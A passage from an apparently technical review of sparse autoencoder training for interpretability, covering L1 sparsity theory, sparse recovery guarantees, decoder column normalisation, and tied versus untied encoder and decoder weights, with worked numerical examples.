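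An SAE has only one step, but training can adjust its encoder rows and biases to suit the data. The better encoder in the three-latent example used negative weights to do this, though it got the strength wrong for a weaker input. So the ReLU encoder can solve the problem exactly when the dictionary's columns are perpendicular, but for the dictionaries people use in practice it learns an approximation.

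### How much the convexity argument supports

For a fixed dictionary, the SAE's loss is convex in the code, because both the squared error and the L1 norm are. For fixed codes, the squared error is also convex in the decoder matrix. Classical dictionary learning uses this by alternating between finding codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes.

But the loss is not convex in both at once. Suppose half of the inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents, tied weights and zero biases has these two vectors as its dictionary columns. It reconstructs every input perfectly, with an L1 norm of 1. Swapping its latents gives a second SAE with the same loss. If the loss were convex, the SAE halfway between the two could not have a higher loss. But both of its columns are (0.5, 0.5), and it reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error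 is 0.5 and the L1 norm is still 1, so the loss is higher. Every dictionary with distinct columns has such reordered copies. The halfway point also breaks the rule that columns have length one, so the set of allowed dictionaries isn't convex either.

Even with the dictionary fixed, training the encoder can get stuck. For example, a latent with a one-dimensional input of 1, a dictionary column of 1 and an encoder weight w has activation ReLU(w). With λ = 0.5, the loss for positive w is (1 − w)² + 0.5w, which has a minimum of about 0.44 at w = 0.75. For negative w, the ReLU outputs 0, so the loss is 1 and its slope is zero. Training that starts at w = −1 therefore stays there. This is the same problem that makes L0 unusable, since L0 has zero slope almost everywhere.

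Once training is over, we can freeze the dictionary and, because the remaining problem is convex, use a standard solver to compute the best L1 code for any activation vector. We can then measure how far the encoder falls short of that code. Convexity does not guarantee that training an SAE will find the best dictionary, or even a good one.

The more practical reason to use L1 is its usable gradient. The penalty's gradient is λ for every active latent, however large the activation, so weak activations that contribute little to the reconstruction shrink to zero. Many other increasing functions of f, including the square root and curves that level off, would also push weak activations to zero, so the gradient alone isn't a reason to choose L1 over them. L1's other advantages are modest: it takes one line of code, it has no shape parameter to tune, and its slope doesn't grow without limit near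 zero as the square root's does. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed the method in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* as one of the simplest and most scalable options, and were slightly surprised that it recovered the true features in their synthetic data.

### When the lowest-L1 code is the sparsest

The example at the start of this section showed that L1 can choose a code with too many active latents. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, found a condition that rules this out. Let μ be the largest overlap in the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute dot product between two different columns of length one. If x has an exact code with fewer than

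½(1 + 1/μ)

active latents, that code is the sparsest exact code for x, and it is also the only one with the lowest L1 norm.

Bruckstein and colleagues give a proof whose main idea is that overlapping columns can replace one another only if many of them change at once. Suppose f is the sparse code and f + e is another exact code. The changes must cancel out, so W_d e = 0. Taking the dot product with column i shows that the change e_i must be offset by the changes in the other latents, each weighted by an overlap of at most μ. It follows that

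|e_i| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) · ||e||₁

so no single latent can account for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total change. If f has k active latents, they account for at most k times that fraction. When k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), this is less than half. Changes to active latents can lower the L1 norm by at most their own size, while changes to inactive latents raise it by their full size. More than half of the total change is of the second kind, so the L1 norm goes up.

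For 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0413 by the lower bound on overlaps given earlier. The limit is then at most ½(1 + 24.2), or about 12.6, so the theorem covers at most 12 active latents. The guarantee will be weaker for any real dictionary. Among 4,096 random directions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.23, which reduces the guarantee to two active latents. If just two columns had an overlap of 0.5, the guarantee would cover only one active latent. In the five-column example, the largest overlap is about 0.94, so the theorem doesn't cover codes with two active latents, and L1 did get that case wrong.

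These limits are pessimistic because the theorem must hold for every possible set of active latents and uses only the largest overlap between any two dictionary columns. Bruckstein and colleagues tested typical cases with a random dictionary of 200 columns in 100 dimensions. Its largest overlap was 0.424, so the theorem guaranteed recovery with only one active column. They then drew 100 random sparse codes at each level of sparsity, and L1 minimisation recovered codes with up to 26 active columns.

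In the typical case, for random dictionaries with many more columns than dimensions, L1 minimisation switches from almost always succeeding to almost always failing at around d/(2 ln(m/d)) active columns. With d = 512 and m = 4,096, the limit is about 123, ten times the best worst-case guarantee. The formula is only accurate when m is far larger than d. Otherwise it can give a limit that is much too high, such as 72 for the dictionary of 200 columns. More importantly, a language model's features are neither random directions nor active in random combinations, so the true limit for activation vectors could be well below 123. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the features.

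Weaker guarantees still hold when there is noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that if overlaps are small and the code is sparse enough, the error in the recovered code grows at most in proportion to the noise. In the version that Bruckstein and colleagues quote for L1, the number of active columns must be below ¼(1 + 1/μ), half the earlier limit. The best possible dictionary of 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions would allow at most six active columns. With four active, the error in the code could be up to about 3.2 times the length of the noise vector.

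### Selecting the right latents

Even when the error in the code is small, the wrong latents can be active. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu studied when the lasso selects the right variables in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006), and their condition depends on the particular set of active columns instead of the worst pair in the dictionary. For a non-negative code without noise, we can derive it from the soft-thresholding formula. At the best code, the reconstruction error has a dot product of exactly λ/2 with every active column, because the penalty lowers each activation by that amount. An inactive latent stays off only if its own column's dot product with the error is no more than λ/2. If we approximate that column as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active columns, its dot product with the error is λ/2 times the sum of the weights. So the latent stays off if the weights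 add up to less than 1.

Zhao and Yu called this the irrepresentable condition. In their setting, signs also matter, and they showed that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right variables as the number of observations grows. In an SAE, by contrast, the number of "observations" for each code is fixed at d, but the condition is still a useful test of a dictionary.

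The three-latent example fails this condition. Suppose the model's true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active, with strengths 2 and 1. The third column, (0.6, 0.8), equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and these weights add up to 1.4, which is more than 1. The L1 penalty therefore favors a code that uses the third latent. The true code has an L1 norm of 3, while activations of 1.25 on (1, 0) and 1.25 on (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct (2, 1) exactly with a norm of 2.5. If the only active feature is (0.6, 0.8), the weights for the other two columns are 0.6 and 0.8, each below 1, and the penalty selects the right latent. The failure comes from columns that lie between two active features, and features that often occur together create an incentive to learn such columns during training.

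### Recovering known features from synthetic data

These theorems assume the dictionary is known. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested the harder problem, in which an SAE must also learn the dictionary. They generated data from known features so they could compare the learned dictionary with the true features.

Their features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with five active on average in each data point. Each active feature had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To make the data more realistic, they made some features much more common than others and made some pairs tend to occur together. The SAE had a ReLU encoder with a bias and a decoder with unit-length columns and no bias. The standard runs used 512 latents. For random directions like these, the largest overlap would typically be a little under 0.3, so Donoho and Elad's theorem would cover at most two active features,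 even if the dictionary were known.

They measured recovery with the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, they found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities over all features. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while 512 random columns would score about 0.2. Duplicate columns and surplus columns that match no feature don't lower the score. The score also depends only on the decoder, so it doesn't measure whether the latents fire on the right inputs.

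The SAE recovered the features well when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Conjecture's loss averages the squared error over the 256 entries of the input and the L1 term over the latents. To get the equivalent coefficient λ for a loss that sums both terms, we multiply by 256 and divide by the number of latents. With 512 latents, the good range becomes λ = 0.015 to 0.15. The soft-thresholding formula then gives thresholds of about 0.008 to 0.075, which are low compared with feature strengths of up to 1.

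Below that range, the SAE could reconstruct the data accurately, but its dictionary columns did not match the true features. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that sparsity pressure matters. When the coefficient was too high, the reconstruction error jumped, and eventually no latents were active.

The size of the dictionary mattered less. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered the features almost completely, and the similarity score fell slowly as dictionaries grew beyond the right size. Larger dictionaries appeared to need larger coefficients, but at least part of this came from averaging the penalty over the latents. A printed coefficient of 0.1 means λ = 0.05 with 512 latents and only 0.006 with 4,096. In a later comment on the post, its lead author called dividing by the dictionary size "pretty silly" and said it had made the right settings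 harder to find.

An appendix describes an SAE trained with random noise, a method that earlier work had found to produce sparse codes. On simplified data with equally common and uncorrelated features, this SAE also recovered the true features, though usually with a very slightly lower score and over a narrower range of settings than with the L1 penalty. So the L1 penalty was not the only form of sparsity pressure that worked well in these experiments.

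One sign the team used to judge whether an SAE had found the right features was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since two SAEs that both find the true features should match each other. This can be checked on a real model, where the true features are unknown. On synthetic data, agreement peaked at the right dictionary size and L1 coefficient. The team then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and agreement never exceeded about 0.4. The lead author later strongly suspected that those SAEs had not trained for long enough. The synthetic data may also have been too easy, with only two features per dimension, no background noise and a single fixed direction for each feature. The experiments therefore show that an L1-trained SAE can learn a true dictionary when the data are generated from one, but they can't show that a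 language model has such a dictionary.

### What identifiability theory adds

Researchers later studied when an SAE's best solution must be the true set of features, a property called identifiability. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025), Jingyi Cui and colleagues give conditions for this: the true features must be extremely sparse, the SAE's own code must be sparse, and the SAE must have enough latents. Researchers can control the last two by choosing λ and m, but no choice of penalty changes how sparse the true features are, because that is a property of the model under study.

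Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may fail to find the right code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity can't in general recover sparse codes accurately, even when a full sparse search can. It also reports that more expressive encoders recovered the codes better with little extra computation.

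This seems to conflict with a result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, but their features are either on or off. For such features, a one-step ReLU readout identifies every active set up to a size on the order of √d if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. The worst-case guarantee for L1 minimisation grows at the same rate, because μ can't be much smaller than 1/√d in a strongly overcomplete dictionary. When strengths vary, however, a feature of strength 10 adds 1 to the dot product of any column that overlaps it by 0.1, as much as that column's own feature would add at strength 1. An L1 solver can subtract the strong feature's contribution before estimating the weak one. A one-step encoder needs a threshold high enough to exclude that contribution, so it misses the weak feature too, unless the encoder's rows happen to cancel the overlap.

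## Why decoder columns are held to unit length

The comparisons of L1 norms so far have assumed that every decoder column has length one. If training could change the lengths, it could shrink the penalty to almost nothing without making the code sparser.

To see how, take latent i and multiply its encoder row w_i and its bias b_e,i by a positive number c. For positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so the activation becomes c f_i on every input. Now divide the column d_i by c. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction is

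(c f_i)(d_i/c) = f_i d_i

which is the same as before. The latent also fires on exactly the same inputs, because c multiplies both the dot product and the threshold. But its share of the penalty has gone from λf_i to cλf_i. With λ = 0.5 and the input (1.2, 1.6), one latent gives these figures:

| c | Encoder row | Bias | Activation | Column | Contribution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
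| 1 | (0.75, 1) | −0.5 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.075, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.2 | (6, 8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | (0.0075, 0.01) | −0.005 | 0.02 | (60, 80) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.01 |

As c approaches zero, so does the penalty. Shrinking c for every latent brings the loss as close as we like to the squared error alone, whatever the value of λ. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives this as the reason for holding the columns to exactly unit length.

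The penalty also stops favouring sparse codes. In the three-latent example, the penalty was 1.4 for the code with two active latents and 1.0 for the code with one. If the first two columns were ten times as long, the penalty for the two-latent code would fall to 0.14, lower than for the one-latent code.

Without a constraint, gradient descent tends to lengthen the decoder columns. Suppose the encoder has settled, so that making a latent's activations 1 per cent stronger would reduce the squared error by exactly as much as it added to the penalty. Making the latent's column 1 per cent longer would change the reconstruction in the same way but add nothing to the penalty, so gradient descent lengthens the column of any latent that fires. It is less clear how much harm this does in a training run of ordinary length, since Neel Nanda found interpretable latents in his replication even though its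 columns drifted.

The constraint is older than language-model SAEs. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) writes the classical sparse coding problem with columns of length at most one. An upper limit is enough because lengthening a short column allows smaller activations for the same reconstruction, which lowers the penalty, so every column in use ends up at the limit. Setting the length to one is a convention. With columns of length 2, each activation would be half as large, and a coefficient of λ would have the same effect as λ/2 with columns of length one.

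### Tied weights close only part of the loophole

Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, so shrinking an encoder row to lower the penalty also shrinks the matching decoder column, which would need to grow to compensate. For some features, the penalty can still be lowered in another way.

Suppose a feature has the direction u, of length one, and appears in the input with strength t. A tied latent with the row su has the activation ReLU(st + b), where b is its bias, and when it fires it contributes

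s(st + b)u = (s²t + sb)u

To reconstruct tu exactly at two different strengths, the latent needs s² = 1 and sb = 0. A feature whose strength varies therefore fixes the row length at 1 and the bias at 0. (This holds only for exact reconstruction. Once the loss accepts some error, the penalty still favours a row slightly longer than 1.)

If the feature is always either 0 or 1, however, the latent has to be right at only one positive strength. That requires s² + sb = 1, so

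b = 1/s − s

When s ≥ 1, this bias is zero or negative, so the latent stays off when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, the activation is s + (1/s − s) = 1/s. The reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is λ/s.

| Row length s | Bias | Activation at strength 1 | Output at strength 1 | Output at strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
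| 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 |

This is limited because the latent multiplies any deviation from strength 1 by s², as the last column shows. A long row is therefore useful only if the feature's strength hardly varies. In a language model, interference from other features would disturb even a feature that was strictly on or off. Training would probably produce moderate row lengths that differ between latents. The penalty would then be smaller for features of steady strength than for features of varying strength, although both count equally towards L0.

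Cunningham and colleagues also normalise the rows of their shared matrix. They explain in a footnote that the model could otherwise reduce the sparsity term by enlarging its feature vectors.

### Keeping the length fixed during training

The simplest way to enforce the constraint is to take an ordinary training step and then divide each column by its length. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, does this after every step. So does *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

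Bricken and colleagues began with the same method but found that it interacts badly with Adam, the optimiser they used. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The gradient for a column usually has a part that points along the column and would only lengthen it. The reset cancels the lengthening, but that part of the gradient remains in Adam's averages.

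Suppose a column is (0.6, 0.8) and its first gradient lies entirely along it, so that growing the column would lower the loss but turning it would not. Resetting the column to unit length should then return it to where it started. But on the first step, Adam divides each entry's gradient by that gradient's own size, so both entries move by the same amount. With a step of 0.01 (far larger than usual), the column becomes (0.61, 0.81), and dividing by its length gives about (0.602, 0.799), so it has turned slightly even though the gradient didn't call for a turn. In later steps, the part of the gradient along the column also inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes the useful turns smaller.

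Their solution was to remove the part of the gradient parallel to the column before Adam receives it. If g is the gradient and u the column, both as vectors, then g is replaced by

g − (g·u)u

In the example this leaves zero, and the column stays still. Bricken and colleagues report a "small but real" reduction in total loss.

The reset is still needed after the projection. By Pythagoras, a step at right angles to a unit-length column makes it slightly longer, and Adam's entry-by-entry division can give the step a component along the column again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs differ between random seeds, both projects the gradient and resets the column to unit length.

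A different approach is to let the stored columns have any length and normalise them each time the network runs. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, do this in a ReLU autoencoder for attention queries (the vectors a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens). The decoder uses

v/max(||v||, γ)

in place of the stored column v. The small constant γ prevents division by zero, and because it can only make a column shorter than one, it does not reopen the loophole.

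With this method, the length of v has no effect on the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to v and needs no separate projection. But if v grows longer, the column changes direction more slowly, because a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

### Putting the column length into the penalty

The other remedy is to leave the columns free and charge for their length. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published in April of that year, replaced the L1 penalty with

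λ Σ f_i ||d_i||

With a penalty of f_i||d_i||, rescaling a latent no longer changes the loss. Multiplying the activation by c and dividing the decoder column by c leaves both the penalty and the reconstruction the same.

It follows that this loss has the same minima as the original one with unit-length columns. Take any SAE with free columns and rescale each latent with c = ||d_i||. Its column now has length one, and its encoder row and bias have absorbed the old length. The loss has not changed, and since every ||d_i|| is now 1, the penalty is the ordinary L1 norm. So every SAE with free columns has a unit-length version with the same loss. In the other direction, an SAE with unit-length columns is already one of the SAEs that the new loss allows, and its loss is the same under both formulas. Neither version can therefore reach a lower loss than the other. (A column of length zero can't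 be rescaled, but its latent contributes nothing and costs nothing, so a latent that never fires can take its place.)

Anthropic applies this conversion after training, multiplying each encoder row and bias by the length of the corresponding decoder column and dividing the column by that length. This makes the analysis code simpler.

If the minima are the same, any advantage must come from how training proceeds. One likely difference is how fast columns turn. Adam's steps are about the same size regardless of the gradient's scale, so a column of length 0.1 turns roughly ten times as far in one step as a column of length 1. Letting the lengths vary therefore gives each latent something like its own learning rate.

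Column length also matters at the start of training. In the new recipe, the columns start in random directions with a length between 0.05 and 1, and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose. With zero biases, about half of the latents fire on any input, and their contributions sum to roughly s²m/(2d) times the input, where s is the starting length. For 131,072 latents on 512 dimensions, that is 128 times the input with s = 1 but only about 1.3 times with s = 0.1. This fits Anthropic's remark that the error at initialisation grows with m. A good start doesn't require free columns, however, because unit-length columns with encoder rows of length 0.01 would produce the same initial output as s = 0.1.

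Anthropic believed that the new penalty was the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With many latents, the old setup had often produced a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. With the new setup, the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew to several million latents. At the end of training, fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead (inactive on 10 million samples), and Anthropic no longer restarted them.

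However, the new recipe also scaled the activations to a standard size, clipped large gradients, lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, raised λ gradually at the start and no longer subtracted b_d from the encoder's input. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so its ranking of the penalty is an informed opinion. The share of dead latents also did not stay low in larger autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the same penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and found about 2 per cent dead among 1 million latents, 35 per cent among 4 million and 65 per cent among 34 million.

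Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested the new penalty outside Anthropic in *Jumping Ahead*, where they call it "reparameterisation-invariant L1". They trained gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, on the language model Gemma 2 9B. With the new penalty, these SAEs reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without the restarts for dead latents that the ordinary L1 penalty required. This supports Anthropic's account of dead latents, but the comparison isn't clean, because the team also changed which parts of the loss could train the decoder.

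Designs without an L1 penalty help to show whether column length matters apart from the loophole. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k highest activations, so it has no sparsity penalty to exploit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls normalising the columns optional in this design, but reports that it slightly improves reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* reports that, in a design that penalises L0 directly, dropping the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. With an L1 penalty, the column lengths still need some control, but the evidence for any particular method is modest.

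The weighted penalty has a clearer advantage when one latent has several columns. A crosscoder, which is related to the SAE, can reconstruct the activations of several models from one shared code, with a separate column for each model. If all of these columns had length one, a latent would contribute equally to every model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that instead multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's column lengths, so the individual lengths can differ. The paper itself uses a variant of TopK, partly because the number of active latents was more stable when the models' activations differed in scale.

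### What the activations measure

With unit-length columns, the length of a latent's contribution is

||f_i d_i|| = f_i

so a latent with an activation of 3 adds a vector three times as long as one with an activation of 1. We can compare different latents in this way only because their columns have the same length. With free columns, the comparable quantity is f_i||d_i||, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* defines as the feature activation.

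A small change in one direction may affect the model's predictions more than a large change in another, so a longer contribution isn't necessarily more important. The lengths add up to the length of the reconstruction only if all the active columns point the same way. For example, contributions of length 3 and 4 at right angles give a vector of length 5.

Comparing activations between two SAEs requires more care. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that setting a latent to 1 in two different SAEs may not be an equal intervention, and recommends recording how each SAE scales its inputs as well as its column lengths. Anthropic's recipe scales activation vectors with d entries to an average length of √d, which is about 22.6 when d is 512. An activation of 1 then adds a vector about 4 per cent as long as a typical input. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*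 were trained on vectors with a mean squared length of one, so an activation of 1 adds a vector about as long as a typical input.

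## Tied and untied encoder and decoder weights

The encoder row w_i determines when a latent fires, so its dot product with the input has to be high when the latent's feature is present and low when only other features are. The decoder column d_i is what the feature adds to the activation vector, and its length sets the scale of the latent's activations. If all feature directions were perpendicular, one vector could serve perfectly as both. When directions overlap, the best vector for detecting a feature usually isn't the feature's own direction.

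Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector to encode and decode each feature (tied weights), while Bricken and colleagues trained separate vectors. *Broken Latents*, a post with experiments on toy data, notes that tied weights became less popular after Anthropic stopped using them.

### The case for one matrix

Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the encoder and decoder weights. They expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same, or nearly so. Tying also halves the memory. With 131,072 latents on 512 neurons, it would remove about 67 million of the 134 million parameters. Finally, tying gives each feature a single direction, so anyone comparing a latent with a known direction doesn't have to choose between its encoder and decoder vectors.

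If a later layer of the model simply reads a feature by projecting onto its direction, the feature's encoder and decoder directions should agree. But training can tilt the later layer's weights away from that direction to avoid interference, just as it can tilt an untied encoder row.

Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the weights on residual streams. On MLP activations, tying reduced performance and many latents died, while more latents stayed alive with separate matrices. One possible reason is that MLP activations are rarely far below zero, so the vectors have a large shared component and the decoder columns overlap more.

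### Two columns with a cosine of 0.8

Suppose two features have the directions d_1 and d_2, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). If their strengths are t_1 and t_2, the input is x = t_1 d_1 + t_2 d_2. A tied encoder with unit-length rows uses d_1 to detect the first feature and gets

d_1·x = t_1 + 0.8 t_2

When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the dot product of the first latent's encoder row with the input is 0.8. A bias of −0.8 keeps the latent's activation at zero, but it also reduces the activation from 1 to 0.2 when only the first feature is present.

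An untied encoder can use a different row:

w_1 = (d_1 − 0.8 d_2)/0.36

Its dot product is (1 − 0.64)/0.36 = 1 with d_1 and (0.8 − 0.8)/0.36 = 0 with d_2, so it recovers t_1 exactly without a bias, whatever the value of t_2.

| Input | Tied, no bias | Tied, bias −0.8 | Untied, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Feature 1 at strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 at strength 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
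| Feature 2 at strength 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both at strength 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The bias works only for the strength we chose it for. At strength 2, the second feature overcomes the bias and produces a false activation four times as strong as the correct one in the first row.

The price of the untied row is its length, 1/0.6 or about 1.67. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction adds noise of 0.1 to the tied reading and 0.167 to the untied one. The price rises steeply as columns get closer: at a cosine of 0.95, the row would need a length of 3.2. An encoder can also cancel only part of the overlap, at a lower price:

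| Row for latent 1 | Reading on d_1 | Reading on d_2 | Length | Cosine to d_1 | Cosine to latent 2's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (d_1 − 0.5 d_2)/0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (d_1 − 0.8 d_2)/0.36 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The last column of the table assumes that latent 2 has the mirror-image encoder row. If the encoder cancels the overlap completely, two latents with similar decoder columns have encoder rows that point in largely opposite directions.

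Bricken and colleagues observed a milder version of this in their trained autoencoders. Three latents respond to different kinds of base64 text, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Their decoder columns are similar. Their encoder rows are also similar, but the angles between them are larger, which helps distinguish the three kinds of text. If the rows behave like those in our two-column example, they cancel only part of the overlap, and the biases handle the rest.

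### Where the interference goes

Untying can't remove interference from a whole overcomplete dictionary. Suppose every row reads exactly 1 on its own column. The readings of all rows on all columns form the m × m matrix W_e W_d, which has rank at most d because it passes through only d dimensions. A matrix of that rank with ones on its diagonal must have non-zero entries elsewhere, and their root-mean-square size is at least

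√((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

This is the same expression as the lower bound on the largest overlap between directions, which is about 0.041 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. Tied weights with random unit-length columns already come close, at about 0.044.

If the columns are spread out evenly, untying the weights barely reduces the average interference between them. But it lets the encoder reduce interference between near-identical columns in exchange for slightly more between columns whose features rarely occur together. Untying is therefore more useful for dictionaries with families of similar latents, such as the base64 group.

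### How far trained rows and columns differ

In his replication, Neel Nanda found that an untied autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights were clearly related but not nearly tied. Leaving out the very rare latents, the median cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column was 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in his model's 2,048-dimensional MLP space. The distribution across latents looked slightly bimodal, with a large peak around 0.5 and another around 0.75.

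Cancellation may not be the only reason that an encoder row has a cosine of 0.5 to its decoder column. The row can also contain components along which the activations hardly vary. These have almost no effect on the latent's activation, so training does little to remove them, and they lower the cosine without helping detection. If cancellation were the only cause, the other columns would have to account for 75 per cent of the column's squared length. This is because the shortest row that has a dot product of 1 with its own column and 0 with a group of others has a cosine to its column equal to the length of the part of the column that the others can't reproduce.

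*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers a better test. Its SAEs for text embeddings had a mean encoder–decoder cosine of 0.57, and the cosine tended to be lower for latents that were more similar to another latent. Interference would explain this pattern, but useless leftover components in the encoder rows would not obviously do so.

The gap also varies between SAEs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured it in two public collections of later designs. For Gemma Scope, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, the mean cosine was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama Scope, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, it was much lower at every depth. The two collections differ in both model and training recipe, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

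### The same freedom can produce false exceptions

The negative weight on d_2 in our untied row cancels interference. A negative weight can also switch a latent off when its feature is present, which lowers the sparsity penalty but makes the latent less interpretable.

*Broken Latents* shows this with four perpendicular features, so there is no interference to cancel. Each feature occurs independently with probability 0.2 and has a strength of 1. The untied SAE had eight latents, four more than it needed. One of the extra latents learned the combination of two features, and the latents for those two features switched off whenever both were present.

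Using a single latent for the pair lowers the L1 penalty. Representing the two features separately takes two activations of 1, for an L1 norm of 2, while a unit-length decoder column halfway between them needs one activation of √2, or about 1.41. To switch off the first feature's latent when both features are present, an untied encoder can use the row e_1 − e_2, where e_1 and e_2 are the two feature directions. This row gives 1 for the first feature alone and 0 for both together. A tied encoder with the correct column e_1 gives 1 in both cases, so no bias can separate them. In the experiment, the tied SAE learned exactly one latent per feature, and its other four latents died.

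A similar problem arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The latent for the general feature may stay off whenever the latent for the specific one fires, which is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for two such features, untied encoders and decoders can keep the reconstruction perfect while absorption increases, and that more absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights solved the problem in its toy models.

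This weakens the evidence from the base64 latents. The differences between encoder rows and decoder columns show that training uses the extra freedom, but not whether it does so to separate features or to write exceptions into them. In a real model, where the true features are unknown, the same negative weight could serve either purpose.

However, tying the weights did not reliably solve the problem. When *Broken Latents* trained a tied SAE with only five latents on 20 features, some of which implied another, the latents mixed several features. This case could be the more realistic one, since a large language model may well have more features than an SAE has latents. *Broken Latents* also reports problematic patterns in tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

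Tying also biases the learned directions. A tied SAE can reduce interference between two latents only by making their columns more perpendicular. This helps when the true features are perpendicular, as most of those in *Broken Latents* were. But if the true directions have a cosine of 0.8, the same pressure pulls the learned columns away from them. Each latent's single vector is then a compromise between detecting the feature and representing it, so tying doesn't guarantee that the learned direction is right. The post tested overlapping features only at cosines of about 0.05, so its results are weak evidence about families of very similar features.

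### Starting tied and training free

Many later SAEs initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then train the two matrices separately. This tied initialisation lets the encoder rows learn different directions from the decoder columns, but it doesn't save memory because both matrices must be stored.

The effect of one latent on the loss suggests why the start matters. Let r be the reconstruction error without the latent. If the latent has activation f and column d_i, it changes the squared error by

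f² − 2f(d_i·r)

and adds λf to the penalty. If the row and the column start in unrelated random directions, then d_i·r is about as likely to be negative as positive when the latent fires. The second term averages out to roughly zero, and firing adds f² + λf to the loss. Training therefore pushes the activation down, and the latent may die before its column has turned towards anything useful. If the row starts along the column, the latent fires when the input points in the column's direction, so a small contribution usually reduces the error.

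*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* identifies two important measures against dead latents: tied initialisation and an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Up to 90 per cent of latents died in its experiments without any countermeasures, compared with only 7 per cent in its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and used both measures. These figures don't separate the effects of the two measures, and the large autoencoder used TopK rather than an L1 penalty.

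Anthropic also used tied initialisation for the TopK and gated SAEs it tested in June 2024, as it had in its recipe for the L1 design that April. The original method did something similar when Bricken and colleagues restarted a dead latent, since they pointed its encoder row and decoder column in the same direction. The argument for tied initialisation also applies to L1 training, but most of the direct evidence comes from other designs. Tied initialisation also complicates comparisons of trained SAEs, because rows that start with a cosine of 1 to their columns may end up closer to them for that reason alone.

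### What a gap reveals about a latent

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measured the gap with the dot product

a_i = w_i·d_i

which they call the alignment score. Unlike the cosine, it depends on the lengths of the two vectors, but it stays the same when we multiply the row by a constant and divide the column by it. With unit-length columns, a_i is the amount by which an active latent's activation rises when we add one unit of its own column to the input. A score of 1 means that the latent passes such a change on at the right size. At a score of 0, adding more of what the latent writes has no effect on its activation.

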